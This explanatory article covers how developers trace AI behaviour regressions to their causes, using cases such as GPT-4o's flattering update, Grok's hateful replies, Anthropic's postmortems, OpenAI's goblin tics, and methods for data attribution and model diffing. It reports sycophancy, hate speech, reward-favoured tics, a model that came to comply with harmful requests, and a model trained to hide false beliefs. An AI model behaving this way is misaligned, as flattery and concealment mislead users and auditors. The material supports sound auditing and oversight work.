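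Many half-updated programs don't run at all, which makes the search longer. Keeping related changes together helps. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, the GDB search took 470 tests at first, but only 97 when the researchers grouped changes that affected the same function.

Simple halving fails when two changes cause the fault only in combination. Suppose there are eight changes and the fault requires both 3 and 6. Changes 1 to 4 pass the test, and so do changes 5 to 8, because each half contains only one of the two. Zeller's solution is to keep one half in place while searching the other, which finds both changes in this example after seven tests.

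His method is guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes that causes a failure only under certain assumptions. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) notes one assumption of delta debugging, that adding more changes to a failing version never makes it pass. AI products can easily violate this, because one component may hide a fault in another. Their tests also rarely give a simple pass or fail, so each test may need hundreds of runs, and the developer has to decide what fault rate counts as a failure.

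### Measuring a combined effect

When only a few suspected changes remain, the developer can test every combination of them, which statisticians call a factorial test. For two changes, A and B, this is the four-way comparison that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used. The fault rates here are invented.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 4% | 6% |
| With A | 5% | 15% |

Alone, A adds 1 point and B adds 2. If their effects simply added up, the version with both would have a fault rate of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7%. Its actual rate is 15%, which leaves 8 points that neither change explains alone. The general formula for this interaction is

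I = p(both) − p(A) − p(B) + p(neither).

Ablation alone would give a confusing picture. Removing A from the full version lowers the rate by 9 points and removing B lowers it by 10, which adds up to 19 points, although the rate rose by only 11. Adding A and B separately to the old version raises the rate by only 3 points in total. Comparing all four rates shows that most of the problem comes from the combination, and that removing either change would largely solve it.

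Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single rate because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates. For the 8-point interaction, the 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 11.2 points with 1,000 independent prompts per version, and from 0.8 to 15.2 points with 200.

The number of versions in a factorial test doubles with each additional change, so three changes need eight versions and ten need 1,024. It therefore makes sense to shorten the list by halving before running the factorial test on the changes that remain.

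### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several changes may have acted together to produce the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 10 points and each of three changes raises it by 4. The flattering answer is still 6 points behind with one change and 2 points behind with two. With all three it is 2 points ahead, so training starts to favour flattery, even though each change and each pair had seemed safe.

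OpenAI tested the combined model before launch and still missed the problem. Results from its behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. However, none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the model. The user trial was a poor safeguard because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a model that flatters them.

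OpenAI took two days to notice a problem after the update had reached everyone. Before rolling the update back, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. A new instruction can partly counteract a habit that came from training, so this doesn't mean that the old prompt had caused the flattery.

OpenAI's explanation also changed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its longer account on May 2, it blamed the combination of changes, but this was an early assessment that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales". OpenAI added that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

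OpenAI published no factorial test of the three changes it named. Testing every combination would have required eight versions of the model, most of them trained specially for the test. Without those results, we can't rule out that the feedback signal caused nearly all of the unexpected behaviour.

The company nevertheless promised to treat problems such as deception and unwanted personality changes as reasons to block a launch, even if test results were good and only people's judgement indicated a problem. It also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

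On October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own document, the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2. Because OpenAI now announces such changes, someone who notices worse answers can connect them with a dated update. But the announcement included no comparative results for flattery, which the update was meant to reduce.

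### Three lines in Grok's instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted hateful replies on X in the "MechaHitler" incident. The suspected component was a set of written instructions, which xAI could test without any training. xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the wording responsible (quoted in Willison, 2025).

xAI identified three lines, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values in some circumstances, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

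xAI still had to explain how the lines had got there. In the rest of the statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced them to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update changed code that ran before Grok saw a post, and it unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions. It was live for 16 hours. The wording explains what Grok did, and the code change explains why it started that night.

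This is a more specific diagnosis than OpenAI's, but the statement doesn't include fault rates or establish whether one line would have been enough or the lines reinforced one another. A factorial test of the lines would have needed only eight versions of the prompt. The incident wasn't unique. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three occasions in 2025 when Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other.

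### Faults in the servers and the harness

A model can also seem to get worse even when its weights and instructions have not changed. In August 2025 users complained about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Anthropic's response |
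|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Corrected the routing from September 4 |
| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | Rolled back the change on September 2 |
| Compiler bug | Late August | The most probable next word could drop out of consideration | Rolled back the code from September 4 |

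The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent messages would have a 30% chance of this. The actual messages weren't independent, because follow-ups tended to go to the same server. Some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

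The bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, shows how a component can hide a fault. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a similar problem. The following August they fixed what they thought was its cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Ablation can easily mislead here, because removing a component that didn't cause the fault may still make it disappear.

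Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it rolled back the code there too. This was a sensible precaution for users, but it means the bug's effect on Sonnet 4 is still only suspected. Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong, which made it hard to save the failing inputs.

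Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes what looked like a general decline in Claude Code in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a feature that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. On April 16, it added a system prompt line that limited the length of Claude's messages. Developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API (its programming interface) were unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the surrounding software.

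Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, which took over a week to confirm the cause. The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company says the line hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line from a full prompt can't establish this, because the result mixes the line's own effect with any combined effect. Anthropic would also need to test the line without the other changes, and it published no such comparison.

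Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses, and one said they appreciated the post-mortem but still didn't fully trust it. Anthropic said the repairs were possible because users had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

Sometimes a search finds no main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team after complaints about its coding tool. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches for optional code), then compared types of hardware, software versions and two months of prompt changes. It ruled out the prompt changes and found several small problems. For example, some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

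The team did miss at least one fault that was serious for some users. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes how he traced slow performance to a security change first released on October 1, 2025. The change deleted settings that some programs need to find their software libraries, so those programs fell back on slower code. In his test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. OpenAI had tested the affected version but probably missed the fault because it appeared only on certain set-ups. This is his own account, but OpenAI removed the change from the tool in January 2026 and thanked him in the release notes.

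### What outsiders can find out

That user could trace the fault to a particular change because Codex's code and its history were public. Most people outside a company cannot see the weights or a full list of changes, but they can save prompts and settings and rerun them regularly. They can also vary the parts they control, for instance by switching off memory, installing an older version of a coding tool, or sending the same prompt through the API. If a fault appears in the app but not through the API with the same model and settings, the cause is probably in the app.

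Outsiders can also detect changes that a company doesn't announce. Chauvin and colleagues' method repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over several requests from each period. It then computes

S = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

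where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and m is the number of tokens. To check whether S is larger than chance would produce, it shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recalculates S each time.

Chauvin and colleagues found that tracking a model's log probabilities could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning with LoRA adapters was hard to detect by any method they tried. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. They used the method to monitor 189 services for more than four months. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the log probabilities it needs.

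*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It searches for prompts whose answers can change greatly after even a tiny change to the model, then monitors those answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks whether a provider is secretly answering some requests with a different model. It could detect this after a few hundred queries when 10% of requests were substituted, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services tested.

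Such methods can show when a change happened but not which component caused it. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately don't try to distinguish new training from a new system prompt or different hardware. An outsider who knows the date can compare it with release notes and other users' complaints, but usually needs the company's help to establish the cause.

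## Tracing a behaviour back to a training reward

If a developer traces the behaviour to the model's training, they still have to find out which examples or reward signals caused it. OpenAI described such a search in unusual detail in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Starting with GPT-5.1, its models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often without being asked.

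### From a complaint to one personality

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, no standard test failed, but users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

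A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions. That could be an increase from 4 answers in a million to 11, which hardly anyone would notice, or from 4% of answers to 11%, which would be very strange. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, though it says the prevalence did not look especially alarming at the time. The rate also depends on what users ask about. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression with little connection to what is needed at that point in the text, so mentions of goblins might count in answers about tax but wouldn't in fantasy stories. The paper recommends comparing a model's answers with writing that has a similar purpose and audience.

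GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in early 2026, and this time OpenAI found where the words were concentrated. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio of mentions per response is

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) = 26.7/0.342 ≈ 78,

so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest.

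OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration is only a correlation. The prompt may encourage mentions of goblins, people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, or the training for this personality may have taught the habit. Asking the same questions with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove the difference between users. To test the effect of training, OpenAI had to look at the rewards.

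### What the reward audit counted

OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fantasy story would produce more goblins and might also earn higher scores. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

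The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how often an answer with a goblin beat one without it, or by how much. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits is 21, with the reward favouring the words in 16 of them. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would favour the words about 1.3% of the time. Checking many reward signals makes such a coincidence more likely, but OpenAI suspected the personality training before it looked.

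Even a slight preference can have a large effect because training repeats it. Suppose that answers with a creature word score δ higher on average than the others. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, each step multiplies the odds of the word appearing by

e^(ηδ),

where η is the size of a training step. If ηδ is only 0.001, the odds grow by 0.1% per step, but after 1,000 steps they are 2.7 times as high. For a rare word, that is nearly the same as 2.7 times as many mentions.

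The audit doesn't establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers with goblins may simply have been more playful, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. One way to check is to score pairs of answers that differ only in the word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a similar test with answers to 1,000 prompts, written with and without the word "AI". One model's learned preferences favoured the version with the word in 74.4% of cases. Four separate reward models (models trained to score answers) more often gave the higher score to the version without it.

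However, when the researchers sampled several answers per prompt to select the best one, all four reward models gave higher average scores to answers containing the word, presumably because it came with other qualities that they rewarded. A paired test can therefore show no preference for the word even when the reward signal encourages it in practice. OpenAI's comparison of real training outputs is better evidence of what training encouraged, while paired answers would show whether the word itself mattered.

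OpenAI also knew which words to look for. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an audit that doesn't start with a suspected word. The audit generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, tested them on altered responses, and identified six possible biases, including preferences for needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for features that predict which answer people chose. It recovered known biases about length and formatting, but in one category none of its 95 candidates was significant. This result could mean that the category had no such bias or that the method's features couldn't express it.

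### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why the model mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, a doubling could take the rate from 10% to 20% with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. We would expect this if training made the words more likely by the same factor in every context. Emergent misalignment is a more serious example of training having effects beyond its intended setting.

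This is good evidence of transfer, but another reward that also applied without the prompt could have contributed. A rise of the same proportion in both conditions leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so this stretch of training can't have created much of the 78-fold gap. The gap probably came from the prompt, the users or earlier training. The reward therefore explains the overall rise in goblins better than their concentration in Nerdy responses.

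Later training can spread such a habit further. If the Nerdy reward favours playful answers and some of those mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often. When developers use some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, the model learns to copy the goblins along with everything else. This step works without the Nerdy prompt or the reward, and it can pass the habit to a new model if the developers reuse the examples.

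After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins less often. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

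The loop is a plausible explanation, but any large collection of text will contain some mentions of goblins. OpenAI would need to show that these were more common in the training data than in comparable data from before the habit began, and that removing them reduced the habit. GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the Nerdy reward, and the published account doesn't separate the reward's effect from the loop's.

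For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. It also added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned talk of goblins, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, reasoned that developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so he assumed the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

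Removing a reward for one feature can lead a model to overuse another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that features such as length and formatting tend to occur together, so a model that is no longer rewarded for one may exploit another. To detect this, developers have to examine what the retrained model writes and track features they weren't trying to change, which in this case would mean counting wizards and robots as well as goblins. Filtering training data by word can also miss a habit, because in the experiments on subliminal learning, a model passed on a preference for owls through data that never mentioned them.

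### What a retraining run would add

OpenAI's reward audit found a reward that could have produced the habit, and the training curves showed the habit growing while that reward was in use. This is OpenAI's strongest evidence that the reward caused the habit, but OpenAI doesn't report a training run in which it removed only that reward.

To test whether the Nerdy reward caused the rise in goblin mentions, the developer would start from a copy of the model made before the personality training and repeat that training with and without the reward, using several random seeds for each. If mentions stayed low after training without the reward, whether or not the model was given the Nerdy prompt, the reward caused the rise. If they stayed low only when the model was given the prompt, something else caused the mentions in responses without it. The difference between the runs would also show how much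 of the rise the reward explained, which OpenAI's figures can't show.

The loop complicates this experiment. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that two "what if" questions have the same answer when the training data is fixed but different answers when a model shapes its own later data. In the goblin case, the developer could remove the reward but reuse the later fine-tuning examples, goblins included, which would measure the reward's direct effect. Or it could have the new model write fresh examples, which would measure the total effect, including the loop. OpenAI removed the reward from the next model and filtered its data at the same time, so the change in behaviour measures neither effect.

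OpenAI has rerun training to diagnose a problem before. When it discovered that some graders had accidentally read models' private reasoning, it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. How well people can monitor a model's reasoning is much harder to measure than how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI's measure of this didn't change in the rerun, but Redwood Research noted that the measure could have missed rare, important effects.

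### Estimating which examples taught a behaviour

Searching for a word worked well for goblins, but flattery or bad advice may have no telltale word. Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes. Repeating this for each of 378,341 examples would take as many training runs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes methods that need repeated retraining as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

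Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test answer q, the score is

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the loss on that example or answer. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that makes z more probable also makes q more probable. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move, and its inverse corrects for these changes. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates H. The simplest method leaves H out and compares the gradients directly.

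In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive like "himself", and another on the same data with every such sentence they could find removed. For test cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether the approximations ranked the removed sentences highly.

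The results depended strongly on the property. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property for phrases like "there are few", but only 30% did for reflexives and at most 35% for facts. BM25, a word-matching formula, scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. Many of the "wrong" sentences were still relevant, since a model can learn about "himself" partly from "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, and repeating the experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

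Other comparisons also conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. More computation can help. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports that, on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, retaining more detail from the gradients took longer but brought one method's estimates closer to the results of retraining.

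A method that needs less computation compares a model's intermediate results instead of gradients. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied it to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers had trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After that training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

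The researchers fed the earlier model its own refusals and the later model's compliant answers, and recorded the average difference in its intermediate results between the two. They calculated the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the average. In some of the pairs responsible for the behaviour, the automatic grader had scored a compliant answer above a refusal.

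| Method | Cost of ranking all 378,341 pairs |
|---|---|
| Comparing intermediate results | $30 |
| Comparing gradients | $320 |
| Asking a language model to judge each pair | $500 |

Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, which cut harmful answers by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping their preferred and rejected answers cut harmful answers by 78%. The ranking method that needed the least compute also gave the largest reductions. These retraining results are much stronger evidence of a cause than a ranking alone, though some of the behaviour remained and the main test covered only one behaviour.

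Tracing a behaviour to its source is harder in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data as it learns. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small Qwen model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with ten fine-tuning examples and then with a bonus reward for some answers containing "QZXBT". In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the answers that received the bonus and retraining made the behaviour less frequent by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect, so the answers that received the bonus were known to be the cause.

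The attribution methods picked out the responsible answers at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The bonus had given different scores to answers that would otherwise have tied, and those differences produced larger updates. Among the early steps that had changed the model at all, every method was close to random guessing.

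Nautiyal also tried to rank individual answers. In one test, where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant a perfect ranking, the same trained model gave a score of 0.62 with one set of newly sampled answers and 0.53 with another. The gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone was more promising, as it pointed in the expected direction in all three training runs. In the gradient for the whole answer, the rest of the text obscured this signal. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a developer looking for the source of a strange phrase should start with the phrase itself, then remove the suspected examples and retrain, with a random removal of the same size for comparison.

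## Comparing two versions from the inside

OpenAI could trace the goblins because someone had noticed them. Ordinary testing also depends on someone knowing what to look for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that fixed evaluations detect only what their designers meant to measure. For example, a set of arithmetic questions won't reveal that an update has made a model assume its users are women.

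Model diffing compares two versions of a model and searches for differences that nobody specified in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed, so that they don't have to reread the whole program. They suggest that model diffing could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before launch. Nobody has tested this, but flattery is the kind of change the method is meant to find, because none of OpenAI's launch tests specifically measured it.

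To compare two versions of a model, researchers look at things that are easier to interpret than individual weights. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights slightly, and hardly any has a meaning that a person could read, so a list of the changes would be no use.

| Method | What it compares | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as reader | Written answers | Descriptions of differences | Answers only |
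| Diff Mining | Scores for every possible next token | A ranked list of words | Those scores |
| Activation differences | Average intermediate results | Related words and altered text | The inside of both models |
| Crosscoder | Intermediate results, split into features | Features that belong mostly to one version | The inside of both models, and a training run |

### Reading the answers side by side

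The simplest method is to have a language model compare both versions' answers. Kempf and colleagues gave each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar remarks. Gemini then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version gives shorter answers". The researchers dropped any group in which fewer than 65% of the remarks pointed to the same version.

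They tested the surviving hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge model that didn't know the expected result decided which answer showed the behaviour more, or that neither did. This gives two measures:

frequency = (prompts where the judge chose either version) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where it chose the expected version) / (prompts where it chose either)

Earlier work combined how often a behaviour appears and how often it appears in the expected version into one score, by subtracting the share of wrong choices from the share of right ones. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the expected version, scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but in the expected version only 55% of the time. The score therefore can't distinguish a rare but possibly dangerous behaviour from one that is split almost evenly between the two versions.

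The rival method, from Jiang and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's intermediate result as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, processed all the answers, and the researchers picked out the features active much more often for one version than for the other. Gemini turned these features into hypotheses, as in the other method. Because the features come from Llama and not from the models being compared, both methods work even on models that outsiders can use only through an API.

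Kempf and colleagues compared the methods on two models with known fine-tuning and on a real update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. These are some of the averages they report.

| Measure | Models compared | Language model | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gemini update | 63.4% | 72.3% |
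| Frequency | Gemma, before and after fine-tuning | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interest | Qwen, before and after fine-tuning | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | Gemma, before and after fine-tuning | 4.17 | 2.71 |

The researchers call the methods comparable overall, though the language model's hypotheses held up more often on the data used to generate them. A more abstract result isn't always better, but it can be easier to use. The new version of Gemini used more tables, and the language model's hypothesis described the change that way, whereas the feature-based method reported more "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters". A direct count confirmed the change, which Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the new version's answers, up from 0.7%.

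Both methods found the harmful advice in a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial tips. The language model's description of it was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Someone who read 20 random pairs of answers would have had a 50% chance of seeing no harmful advice. The accuracy figure is uncertain because 3.4% of the 500 prompts is only 17. A description with a true accuracy of 84% would be right all 17 times about 5% of the time.

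Researchers had trained the Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman, but neither method detected this. The model does make this assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave much opportunity for it. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers from either version assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions, so a method that reads answers had little to detect.

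### Diff Mining

A model can change without any noticeable change in its answers. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 to the logit of a token that had a probability of one in a million. Its probability rises to about 20 in a million, which is still far too low for anyone to notice in the answers, but the change is easy to see in the logits.

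Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use these scores to find the words that fine-tuning has made more likely. Both versions process the same ordinary web text, which need have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each context x (the text so far) and each token v, the method calculates

Δᵥ(x) = new logit − old logit.

The method lists the K tokens with the largest increases in each context, then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on. The researchers recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and K = 100, which gives 30,000 contexts. If a vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the increases were random, each token would appear on about 30 lists. If the model was fine-tuned on documents about cakes, "cake" may appear on far more, even when the texts are about something else.

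The hardest test used a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained again to hide them. In an earlier contest with such a model, not every team of auditors succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs in a single pass. For example, it ranked "chocolate" highly, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish.

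The list of words is a clue that someone still has to interpret. "Aluminum", "iron" and "calcium" came from a belief that reward models give higher scores to answers that quote an element's atomic number. An auditor who didn't already know about this belief would see the link to chemistry but could hardly guess the rest. The choice of text also affects which words appear. Spanish and multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

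When fine-tuning covers several subjects, one ranked list mixes them up. Kocher and colleagues can separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups words whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, it produced one group about baking and another about code. A third group contained pieces of words in capitals, an unintended side effect of training that apparently came from capitalised headings in the documents.

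### Differences in intermediate results

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, look further inside. They run both versions on 10,000 samples of web text and record the intermediate results, or activations, in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For position j, they average the difference over all the samples:

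δⱼ = average of (new activation − old activation).

Averaging tends to cancel out whatever is peculiar to one sample, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning has added regardless of the subject.

This push is a long list of numbers, so the researchers use two methods to interpret it. They insert it into the model while the model processes a prompt about repeating words, and see which words come out. They also use it as a steering vector while the model writes. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, as in the owl experiment. Its push translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added more of it and requested a joke about a barista, the model wrote something about "cozy cat coffee".

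To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and had it work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also ask both versions of each model a few questions. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had recognised the broad topic.

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
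| With activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspect the push is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the push with the corresponding part from the base model. The results were consistent with overfitting, since all three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

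### One dictionary for both versions

An average can show that something changed overall, but it mixes all the changes together. A crosscoder separates them by learning one dictionary of features for both versions. It is a sparse autoencoder with two inputs and two outputs. Let x₁ be the old version's activation for some piece of text, and x₂ the new version's for the same text at the same layer. The encoder computes

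z = TopK[½(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂)],

where E₁ and E₂ are matrices, and TopK keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The list z records which features are active and how strongly. Two decoders, D₁ and D₂, then try to rebuild each version's activation from the same list:

x̂₁ = D₁z and x̂₂ = D₂z.

Training adjusts all four matrices until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones. Both decoders use the same z, so feature 500 in one version corresponds to feature 500 in the other, and the two can be compared.

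Column i of D₁ is the direction that feature i adds to the old version's activation, and column i of D₂ is the direction it adds to the new version's. If we call their lengths a₁ and a₂, then

Rᵢ = a₂ / (a₁ + a₂)

shows how far the feature belongs to the new version. A feature that contributes equally to both scores 0.5. If its column has length 9 in the new version and 1 in the old, it scores 0.9, and a developer would examine it first.

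Crosscoders tend to miss the features that matter most after narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of features can be active at a time, and training favours those that both versions share. A feature for a common pattern of grammar improves the reconstruction of nearly every text in both versions, while one for reckless advice rarely improves it, and only in the new version.

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some features for each model by fixing their column in the other decoder at zero. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but usually produced more false alarms. They argue that a safety audit should accept the extra false alarms, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Their design can also compare unrelated models. Using it, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese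 Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

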